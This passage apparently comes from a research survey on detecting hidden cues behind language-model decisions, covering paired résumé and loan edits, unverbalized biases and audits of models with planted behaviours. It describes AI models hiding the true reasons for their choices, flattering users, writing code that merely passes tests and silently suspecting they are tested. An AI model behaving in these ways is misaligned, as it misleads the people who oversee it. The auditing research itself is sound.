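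A model that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes reverse its decision on an unchanged résumé, so the total number of flips is little evidence that a cue matters. Only an imbalance between flips in favor of applicants and flips against them is evidence. This test misses a cue that helps some applicants and harms equally many others, because those flips cancel out.

### Reasons that leave out the cue

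Language models can give reasons for their decisions, so a tester can check whether those reasons include the cue that changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing multiple-choice questions whose correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning (the *chain of thought*) never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer they had chosen. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which extended the work from three kinds of misleading cue to nine, reports a similar effect when a user suggested that a particular answer was right.

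Later models acknowledged cues somewhat more often. Chen and colleagues, as described by Barez and colleagues, included a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that tests of this kind can overstate how often reasoning is misleading.

### A pipeline that proposes its own cues

In those experiments, the researchers had inserted the cue, so they knew what to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for cues that influence a model's decisions in more ordinary cases but rarely appear in its reasoning. They call these cues "unverbalized biases" and use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not.

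A program first sorts the applications that the model under test will judge into ten groups of similar texts, then picks three from each group to get a varied sample of 30. OpenAI's o3, another language model, reads the sample and proposes cues that might influence a decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one. It never sees the tested model's decisions, so its proposals are guesses.

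Another model follows the instructions and writes two versions of each application. A third model rates up to 100 pairs per cue on whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. The pipeline drops a cue if fewer than 75% of its pairs pass, and this removed 235 of 556 proposed cues. Résumé length, for example, was dropped because the shortened résumés had also lost achievements.

The tested model then judges the unaltered applications. If more than 30% of its responses cite a cue as a reason, the pipeline drops that cue because it is not hidden. The pipeline runs the remaining cues through several rounds of paired tests, starting with 200 applications and doubling the sample each round.

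Because it tests many cues, the pipeline applies a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of cues, so with fifty cues each must reach the 0.1% level. Checking the results after every round also raises the risk of a false positive, so the pipeline requires much stronger evidence to stop early. Halfway through the available applications, the required level for fifty cues is about 3 in a million. The pipeline also stops testing a cue when its estimated probability of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, these stopping rules reduced the number of pairs per cue by about 40%.

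In each round, another model reads the tested model's reasoning for the pairs where the decision flipped. If more than 30% of those pairs cite the cue as a justification, the pipeline drops the cue. The cues it reports have a significant effect on decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning.

### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 on three tasks: choosing whom to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 applications) and admitting students (1,500 applications). The pipeline reported 52 effects, nearly all between 2 and 6 percentage points and averaging 3.4. The number of distinct cues is smaller, because the pipeline counted the same cue separately for each model and often tested the same idea in several ways, such as changing a first name or changing pronouns.

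Most of the effects concerned gender, race or ethnicity, and all of these favoured women or minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks had already found the gender and race effects by hand on the same résumés. The pipeline also found cues they had not covered, including fluency in Spanish, flawless English and a formal tone. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Model and task | Cue | Effect on acceptance | Flipped pairs that cite the cue |
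|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | +4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female name and pronouns | +4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | +4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | +3.5 points | 1.0% |

In one of the loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the text described the applicant as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the figure as a possible sign of fraud and rejected the loan. When the text described the applicant as African American, the model treated the same income as a strength and approved the loan. The decision in a single pair could change by chance, so the evidence for the effect is the imbalance across 1,490 pairs.

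The researchers followed up the Spanish result by testing résumés that mentioned other languages. In four models, fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin gave mixed results. This suggests that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies. The evidence is weak, because each comparison used only 200 résumés and none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction.

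Most influential cues were not hidden, because the models cited them in their reasoning. Flawless English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but the reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time. Of the 99 cues that significantly affected QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the researchers report excluding 96 because the model cited them. A model built on the same base but without reasoning training cited nearly the same proportion (104 of 107). Reasoning training therefore made little difference here, although an earlier study found that reasoning models acknowledge using planted hints far more often than other models.

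Newer models may rely less on names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and White names was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2), which rules out a 3-point effect in their setting. But they used only twelve base profiles per task. If a model would clearly accept or reject most of these, a name would rarely change the decision, even if it matters for borderline applicants.

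### How many pairs does it take?

Let *f* be the share of pairs that flip, and Δ the difference between the acceptance rates with and without the cue. The number of pairs needed is approximately

*n* = (*z*_α √*f* + *z*_β √(*f* − Δ²))² / Δ².

For 80% power, *z*_β is 0.84. For a two-sided test, *z*_α is 1.96 at the 5% level and 3.29 at the 0.1% level, which a tester uses when correcting for testing fifty cues.

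A religious cue shifted Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions by 3.7 points. To calculate how many pairs are needed to detect an effect of that size, a tester has to assume a flip rate. A rate of 10% is reasonable because Arcuschin and colleagues observed rates between 5% and 20%. At 10%, the tester needs about 571 pairs for a single cue and about 1,244 pairs per cue when testing fifty.

| Effect | One cue, 10% of pairs flip | Fifty cues, 10% flip | Fifty cues, 20% flip |
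|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 4,266 | 8,534 |
| 3.7 points | 571 | 1,244 | 2,491 |
| 6 points | 216 | 471 | 946 |

The correction adds relatively few pairs per cue. Testing a thousand cues instead of fifty would raise the requirement for a 3.7-point effect from 1,244 pairs per cue to about 1,750. The number of runs grows mainly because every cue needs its own pairs. Fifty cues with 1,244 pairs each take 124,400 runs, since each pair has two versions.

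Pairing saves many runs when there is only one cue. If the tester instead compared applicants with the cue to different applicants without it, and the model accepted half of them, detecting a 3.7-point difference at the 5% level would take about 2,900 applications in each group. Ignoring the pairing also makes confidence intervals too wide. A third of the 52 published effects have intervals that include zero, although all of them passed a strict significance test, because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for independent groups.

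With 1,336 résumés, the hiring test could detect most effects of 4 points or more at a flip rate of 10%, but it had only about a 16% chance of detecting a 2-point effect among fifty cues.

The whole study cost $5,043 in fees for using the models, or about $97 per reported effect. About 70% of that paid for the tested models' responses to the edited applications, of which there were 2.3 million. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487, while Gemma 3 12B cost $31. For a new task with 1,000 applications and 100 cues, the researchers estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested.

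### Planted biases and repeat runs

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the pipeline against known answers by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants according to a cue. They used 20 cues, each in both directions. In half of the 80 cases, the model was told to hide the cue from its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. The pipeline handled 74 cases (92.5%) correctly. It reported 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly reported none of the 40 open ones. In all six misses, the effect on decisions was significant, but the checking model wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the cue.

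This is easier than finding a natural bias. The model had instructions to always approve or reject based on the cue, which should produce much larger effects than 3 or 4 points. The 20 cues also came from the pipeline's own list of proposals, so the experiment didn't test whether o3 would have generated them.

The researchers also ran the full loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds. The pipeline reported a gender effect in all five runs, English proficiency and formal tone in four, and minority ethnicity in two. No reported effect changed direction between runs.

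In a separate test, they rewrote the paired résumés three times for each of nine cues and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B without the usual filters. Each cue's effect had the same direction in all three rewrites, and its size typically varied by less than a point. The four cues the pipeline had previously reported had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the five it had not reported averaged 2.0. When most effects are close to the limit of detection, the cues reported in a single run depend partly on chance, so an unreported cue may matter as much as a reported one.

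### Cues that nobody proposed

The pipeline can find only the cues on its list. A cue that appears in 10% of applications has a 96% chance of turning up at least once among 30 chosen at random, but a cue that appears in 1% has only a 26% chance. If a cue does turn up, o3 still has to flag it as something that might matter. o3 can also propose cues that appear in none of the 30, but these are likely to be familiar ones such as gender and race. The pipeline could easily miss a meaningless tag left by a document scanner, for example.

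People can add cues to the list, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for the language comparison. A loan officer or employment lawyer may know of details that a language model would overlook, but people also tend to suggest cues they already suspect. Doubling the list from fifty to a hundred cues raises the number of pairs per cue by only about 9%, although the total number of pairs more than doubles.

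Testing a long list of attributes takes far fewer trials if many of them vary at once. Researchers who study people's preferences do this in *conjoint experiments*. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, respondents choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. Every choice then provides information about every attribute. Reverse correlation uses the same logic, but varies pixels instead of attributes.

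Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) applied this design to twelve models in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* Each model repeatedly chose among five invented hotels whose rating, price, reviews, other attributes and position in the list varied independently. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, a high price lowered it by 30.0, and an environmental certificate raised it by 11.6. Showing a management reply to guests' reviews made no detectable difference. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as lowering its price by $12 per night, but the models did not name position among their reasons.

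The number of cues determines whether this takes fewer runs than paired edits. Suppose again that the effect is 3.7 points, that 10% of pairs would flip and that the model accepts half of all applications. If each cue appears at random in half of the applications, testing fifty cues together takes about 12,500 runs, compared with 124,400 for paired edits. Testing one cue takes about 5,700 runs with random variation and about 1,140 with paired edits. The two methods take the same number of runs at about five cues.

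Randomly varied stimuli also provide data for predicting a model's new decisions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with four attributes each, and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. The attribute a model named as most important was the most influential one in the regression only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the regression rather than in the models' stated reasons.

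This approach still requires a list of attributes to vary. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) gave GPT models 10,000 random immigration cases but varied only the nine attributes used in an earlier experiment on people, so it could not detect the influence of anything else. Random combinations can also be implausible, like the janitor's income, and a text that has to fit fifty independent attributes will often read strangely.

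An iterative search can extend the list by learning from the tested model's behaviour. *BiasScope* (Lai et al., 2026) does this for language models that grade other models' answers. It starts with known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second model inserts these into the answers, examines the grader's mistakes and proposes related biases. *BiasScope* checks each proposal on separate test data before adding it to the list, and repeats these steps until it finds no more biases or reaches a set limit. The separate data matter because a proposal based on the grader's mistakes will naturally seem to explain them.

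An iterative search can follow up an unexpected response, which o3 could not do because it saw only the applications. But the search costs more on large datasets, and it may stay close to its starting list because each round builds on biases already found. A tester with a fixed budget could reasonably screen a long list of cues with random variation, confirm the strongest with paired edits on new cases, and then use the unexplained decisions to suggest more cues.

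## Does looking inside the model find more, and at what cost?

Three studies from 2026 tested whether internal tools help an investigator who already has black-box access to a language model. Tools that measure the model's sensitivity to its input helped modestly in one study, but most other internal tools made little difference. In a second study, the best black-box tools beat all the internal tools. Each comparison left out something a black-box tester would normally do, so it remains unclear which approach finds more hidden cues.

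### What the internal tools read

A *gradient* gives the slope of a score with respect to each part of the input. A computer calculates it in one *backward pass*, from the output back to the input. *Relevance patching* changes the rules of this pass to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the score.

Other tools read the activations partway through the network. Sparse autoencoders list the features active at each word, usually with a short description of each. The *logit lens* turns the activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. *Circuit tracing* produces a diagram of how features influence one another and the output.

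*Activation readers* are language models that describe activations in words. One kind, the *activation oracle*, answers questions about activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced another kind, made of two models. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information, but nothing directly rewards it for being true.

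### Planted rules and ten random examples

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The decisions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film and whether a request broke a policy. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour, year and price. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these fields. For example, a tree might first check whether the car is new and then compare its price with a threshold.

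For each model, an investigator (another language model, GPT-5.1) received ten random inputs with the model's answers and wrote down its best guess at the rule. A second language model then applied the guess to 90 new inputs. In some runs the investigator also received the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs.

The table shows results for the 240 models, a third of the total, that gave no useful explanation of their decisions. The last column scores how well the guessed rule named the right fields, combining the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that the guess named.

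| Information added to the ten examples | New answers predicted | Right fields named |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| The model's own continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Relevance patching helped much more with finding the fields than with predicting answers. For four-field rules, it raised the field score from 34.0% to 56.7% but the share of correct predictions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tester who knows which fields matter still has to work out the thresholds and how the fields combine. The field score is more relevant to a search for hidden cues, because it measures whether the tester has found the cue.

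With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points in predicting answers, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. They used each tool's output to score the importance of each field in the car task, then measured what made the scores vary. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation with relevance patching, 19% with the gradient and 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens therefore mainly showed that the model had represented a colour or a price, not whether the decision depended on it. Ravichander and colleagues found the same gap between represented and used information with tense.

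### Was the black-box side at its best?

When a model did explain its decisions truthfully, reading the explanation worked at least as well as looking inside the model. It led to 81.8% correct predictions, compared with 79.4% for relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues designed the experiment around this possibility, because they argue that a white-box tool can seem useful when it only helps investigators find something they could have learned by asking the model.

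They state the argument as a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that *W* provides about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already provide. If the tool's output adds no such information, the gain is zero.

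The limit applies to a perfect investigator, and GPT-5.1 fell short of that. A simple program that sampled many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote reached 77.1%, compared with GPT-5.1's 75.0% on the same examples. On models that gave misleading explanations, the program reached 78.5% and relevance patching 78.7%. Some of the advantage of looking inside may therefore come from GPT-5.1's failure to use everything in the examples. However, the program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees and every rule was one. It also named the right fields less often than relevance patching did.

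Using random examples was a greater handicap. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the investigator choose its inputs. To estimate roughly how much that could help with a four-field rule, suppose the investigator starts with every number at the bottom of its range. It then changes each field in turn, moving numbers to the top of their range and switching the fields that have only two values. This takes eleven queries, including the original input.

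The tree for a four-field rule has 16 endpoints, about eight for each answer. Changing a field in the rule moves the input to one of the 15 other endpoints, about eight of which give the opposite answer. The tester would therefore find about two of the four fields on average, and no wrong ones if the model follows the rule exactly. That would score about 67% on the table's measure, compared with 56.7% for relevance patching on ten random inputs. Repeating the test from another input would find some of the missing fields.

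That calculation needs an experimental check, and the edits would reveal little about thresholds. But the calculation shows that *Pando* compares internal tools with passive observation of a few random cases, not with an experiment in which the tester selects each stimulus.

The tools that helped also measure something that a black-box tester can estimate. In *Pando*, the gradient method takes the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" and calculates

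*s_t* = ‖∂(score for yes − score for no)/∂*e_t*‖,

where *e_t* is the list of numbers that represents word *t*. The vertical bars mean the length of the gradient. Adding up *s_t* over the words in a field gives the field's importance. A tester who can read the two scores could edit the field and see how much their difference changes. Doing this for ten fields in ten examples takes 110 runs, while the gradient method takes ten runs and ten backward passes.

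The gradient and the edit can give different results, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to numbers inside the model, while an edit replaces "black" with "white". If the model is already certain of its answer, the gradient may be close to zero even though the edit would reverse the decision. But because the gradient method uses the length of each input's gradient, opposite effects in different inputs don't cancel out the way they do in a classification image.

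### Searching for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave investigators a less structured task. The team built 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model, making four versions of each behaviour for a total of 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in many conversations. Others appeared only when a particular subject came up, such as a piece of legislation on AI.

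The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on every model.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, send them to the model under test and return the results.

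| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied questions with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

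*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes, so it is a white-box tool. The improvement in the first three rows came largely from the varied prompts. When Haiku had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, success stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. Haiku never asked the model to continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

Internal tools raised the average success rate in only one of the four groups of models. In that group of 14 models, the average across five internal tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The rate stayed at about 34% in a second group and fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the remaining two. Even in the group of 14, having the models continue varied passages of plain text was far more successful, at 86.6%.

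Individual cases show why the averages differ. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs and a sparse autoencoder found it in 8. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI policy and criticism of government, which led Haiku to ask about them. An activation oracle found the behaviour in 14 runs, but two of the black-box tools each found it in 15.

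The behaviour closest to a hidden cue came from a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped find this behaviour. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who mentioned working there. Haiku then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, which amounts to editing the cue. This approach succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

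Most of the other behaviours are general tendencies, so *AuditBench* is a better test of finding what a model does than of finding which cue triggers it. The winning tools are also only loosely related to stimulus probing, because a tester using them does not have to vary one cue and measure the effect. These tools work partly because a model that continues a text can reproduce material like its training data, including facts about its own behaviour. The success rates therefore don't measure how often stimulus probing would find a hidden cue.

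They also depend on the investigator. One model wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder's output for this model included a feature for the format of programming contests, but Haiku, the investigator, still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the help an investigator gets in using a technique matters as much as the technique itself, though they think this may change as investigators become more capable.

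### Predicting the effect of an edit

The behaviours in *AuditBench* were planted, which may make them unusually easy for an internal tool to detect. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE, first runs a language model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behaviour in the answers and then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

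In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation program. The program contained a function that produced random numbers, with inputs named "max" and "min". For the values 10 and 2, the model said in 26 of 30 answers that the results would lie between 2 and 9, when they lie between 2 and 11. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which shows that the model had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

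The researchers then tested whether tools for inspecting the model's internals could help predict such results. They showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. In some runs Opus could use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times before answering.

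None of the three tools improved the predictions. The measure was the chance that Opus would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a "no" case. Across 1,294 cases from Gemma-3-27B and several settings for each tool, the tools changed this chance by −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar on a second model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

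The tools' output often included both the cue and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had a natural-language autoencoder description that causally linked the two. Opus usually had to guess the link from the cue and the behaviour appearing near each other.

This result is strong evidence about activation readers, but it can't show that edits are better than internal tools. The edits supplied the correct answers, so they would have won by definition if they had competed as a method. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only behaviours with a fairly clear cause that a prompt edit could expose, which leaves out the cases where an internal tool might be most useful. They did not let Opus change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment, so the result applies only to reading activations, not to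 deleting components or copying activations between runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result. Investigators with natural-language autoencoders outperformed those without them at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the difference arises because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces in its activations even on unrelated prompts, where an investigator can notice that they are out of place. An ordinary word in the prompt doesn't stand out this way, because investigators expect to see it in the activations. If this is right, success on planted behaviours overstates how well activation readers find the cues that models pick up by themselves.

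### What does each method cost?

A gradient takes much less computation than black-box testing when the input has many parts and nobody knows which ones matter. It requires an ordinary run plus a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the run, so the total is about three runs. For a linear model, the gradient is the template itself. A black-box tester would need 150,529 exact scores to recover that template for full-size colour pictures.

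The advantage nearly disappears when there are few parts to test. In *Pando*, changing each of the ten fields takes eleven runs. If a tester suspects only the name on a résumé, comparing two names takes two runs per résumé, which is less computation than one gradient. A gradient is also harder to use when a language model writes several hundred words of reasoning before its decision, because it describes the input's effect on one word at a time, whereas editing the input shows the effect on the final decision.

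The table compares the main costs for one input. A tester has to repeat the runs if the model's answers vary.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one suspected cue | Inputs and outputs | Choosing the cue and checking the edits | 2 runs |
| Changing each of *d* parts in turn | Inputs and outputs | Deciding how to change each part | *d* + 1 runs |
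| Gradient or relevance patching | Weights and activations | Adapting the software to the model | About the cost of 3 runs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Training the autoencoder and describing its features | 1 run, plus reading lists of features |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations | Training two copies of the model | 1 run, plus writing and reading a description for each word examined |

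Training an autoencoder can be expensive, but other people can reuse it once it is published. Zhong and colleagues used published autoencoders for Google's open Gemma models, as did Karvonen and colleagues. If a model's weights are secret, usually only its developer can train an autoencoder for it.

Training a second model may also be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can read most neurons directly, and that the apparent jumble in an early image classifier came mostly from design faults and weak tools. In improved image models, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is correct, an investigator would still have to find out which of the readable neurons affect a particular decision.

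Internal tools also take labour. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their autoencoder and activation oracle too long and noisy to use, so they developed several stages of filtering to apply before giving it to Haiku. In *Pando*, the researchers had to cut the output of circuit tracing to about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) so that GPT-5.1 could read it. They also let an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the investigator. In 78 attempts, the agent raised accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new kind of useful signal.

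Black-box methods also take human labour. Karvonen and colleagues spent the most manual effort on the instructions for recognising a surprising behaviour, because early versions flagged many dull or repetitive cases. After that, each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the thorough version and $0.90 for a shorter one, excluding the cost of running the model under test.

An investigation is this cheap only because the effects are large. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, a difference between rates near 50% has to reach about 25 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. CHIVE would almost certainly miss the effects of 2 to 6 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan and hiring decisions. Their study cost about $97 per reported effect, although that figure includes running the models under test. Internal tools don't remove this expense, because measuring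 how much a cue changes real decisions still requires comparing decisions on many cases.

### Confirming a cause

The best example of an internal tool adding to a black-box test comes from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on 111 real résumés from information technology, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. This instruction seemed to work when the prompt was short and simple. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

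The models did not mention race or gender in their reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and found no acknowledgement of either in its reasoning. Up to this point they had used only black-box methods, finding the cue and measuring its effect with paired edits.

The researchers then removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. But a college also suggests prestige, a region and a kind of education, so this result alone could not show that the models were responding to race.

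To test this, Karvonen and Marks looked for the direction in the activations that distinguishes Black from White applicants. They used a separate set of artificial examples that had nothing to do with colleges. At each layer they took the difference between the average activations for the two groups and rescaled it to get a direction *u* of length 1. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with

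*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

The term *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction *u*. The formula sets this position to the midpoint for every activation and changes nothing else, so the model can no longer use differences along *u*. The researchers did the same for gender.

This change reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, although the direction came from examples that mentioned no colleges. This supports the explanation that the models had inferred race from the college. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain these reductions, because in settings without bias the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

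The direction may still capture a difference between the two groups other than race. Karvonen and Marks partly acknowledge this, writing that they cannot isolate race as the sole mechanism. A black-box tester could investigate the same question by comparing many colleges that differ in prestige or region but have similar students, much as Arcuschin and colleagues used French and German to examine the effect of fluent Spanish. Testing colleges this way would take many more comparisons, and real colleges rarely differ in only one respect.

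In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for bias, but they made the internal change only in four models with published weights. Someone auditing a commercial hiring service without access to the model's weights could repeat the bias tests but not the internal change.

### Cues nobody proposed, and rare triggers

Investigators can only test a cue by editing the input if they already suspect that cue, whereas a sparse autoencoder can list features without a suspected cue. This is a common argument for internal tools, and a result in *AuditBench* supports it. The autoencoder that pointed to AI regulation was run on only 50 general prompts, chosen without regard to which behaviour the model had.

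Karvonen and colleagues doubt that looking inside the model has a large advantage once someone has noticed a behaviour. They tested this on four cases of odd behaviour that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using a tool for examining a model's internals. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the researchers used the tool to trace this to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without its cause to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three suggestions in at least 60% of attempts.

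The experiment covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. The tester also has to make more edits to find the right explanation in a list of plausible ones. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that only an internal tool could have suggested those explanations. The claim is more convincing for a cue that looks meaningless to people, such as a document scanner's tag. A gradient calculated on a loan application containing the tag could draw attention to it.

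A rare trigger is harder for both approaches to find. Random stimuli almost never contain a specific combination of 20 features. A gradient may not help either, because if the model responds only when all 20 are present, changing one slightly has almost no effect while several others are missing. An autoencoder lists only the features active on the inputs someone gives it. An internal tool can find such a trigger only if the model's weights or its activations on other inputs contain some trace of it. The *AuditBench* case shows that this can happen with planted behaviours, but none of the three 2026 studies tested a trigger that rare.

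### Why laboratories still invest in internal tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

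One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anyone who relies on reading a model's outputs and reasoning may therefore miss more problems.

This argument applies less to stimulus probing, which doesn't need the model to explain itself. The paired résumés exposed a bias that was absent from the model's written reasoning. But probing requires running the model again with a changed input. That is often impractical for monitoring a system in use, where an operator may need a warning before the model acts.

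Lindsey also mentions investigations of past incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on real people's computers. These often depend on which circumstances influenced the model and what it was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can test which circumstances mattered by recreating and editing the situation, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in part when they recreated the July 2026 security test. But an edit can't directly show whether a model silently believed it was in a simulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders revealed such unspoken beliefs in Claude Opus 4.6, and that other methods supported the finding. This support matters because several internal tools can also produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

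## How often does each approach report a cue that is not there?

For most approaches, nobody has measured how often they report a cue that is not there. A tester can calculate the risk that chance alone produces a false discovery, and can usually limit it to 5%. But a tester can also be misled because an edit changes more than intended, because people read a shape into a map, or because a tool for examining the network's internals finds patterns even in a network that has learned nothing.

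### Chance patterns in noise maps

Statistical tests start from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no effect. For a noise map, the null hypothesis is that the noise at a pixel is unrelated to the system's answers. If the system answers at random, testing a map's 784 pixels at the 5% level will still flag about 39 of them.

The test also flags pixels falsely when the system does use a cue. If a date stamp covers 25 pixels and the test detects each with 80% probability, it will flag about 20 of the stamp's pixels and 38 others, so about two thirds of the flagged pixels would be false discoveries.

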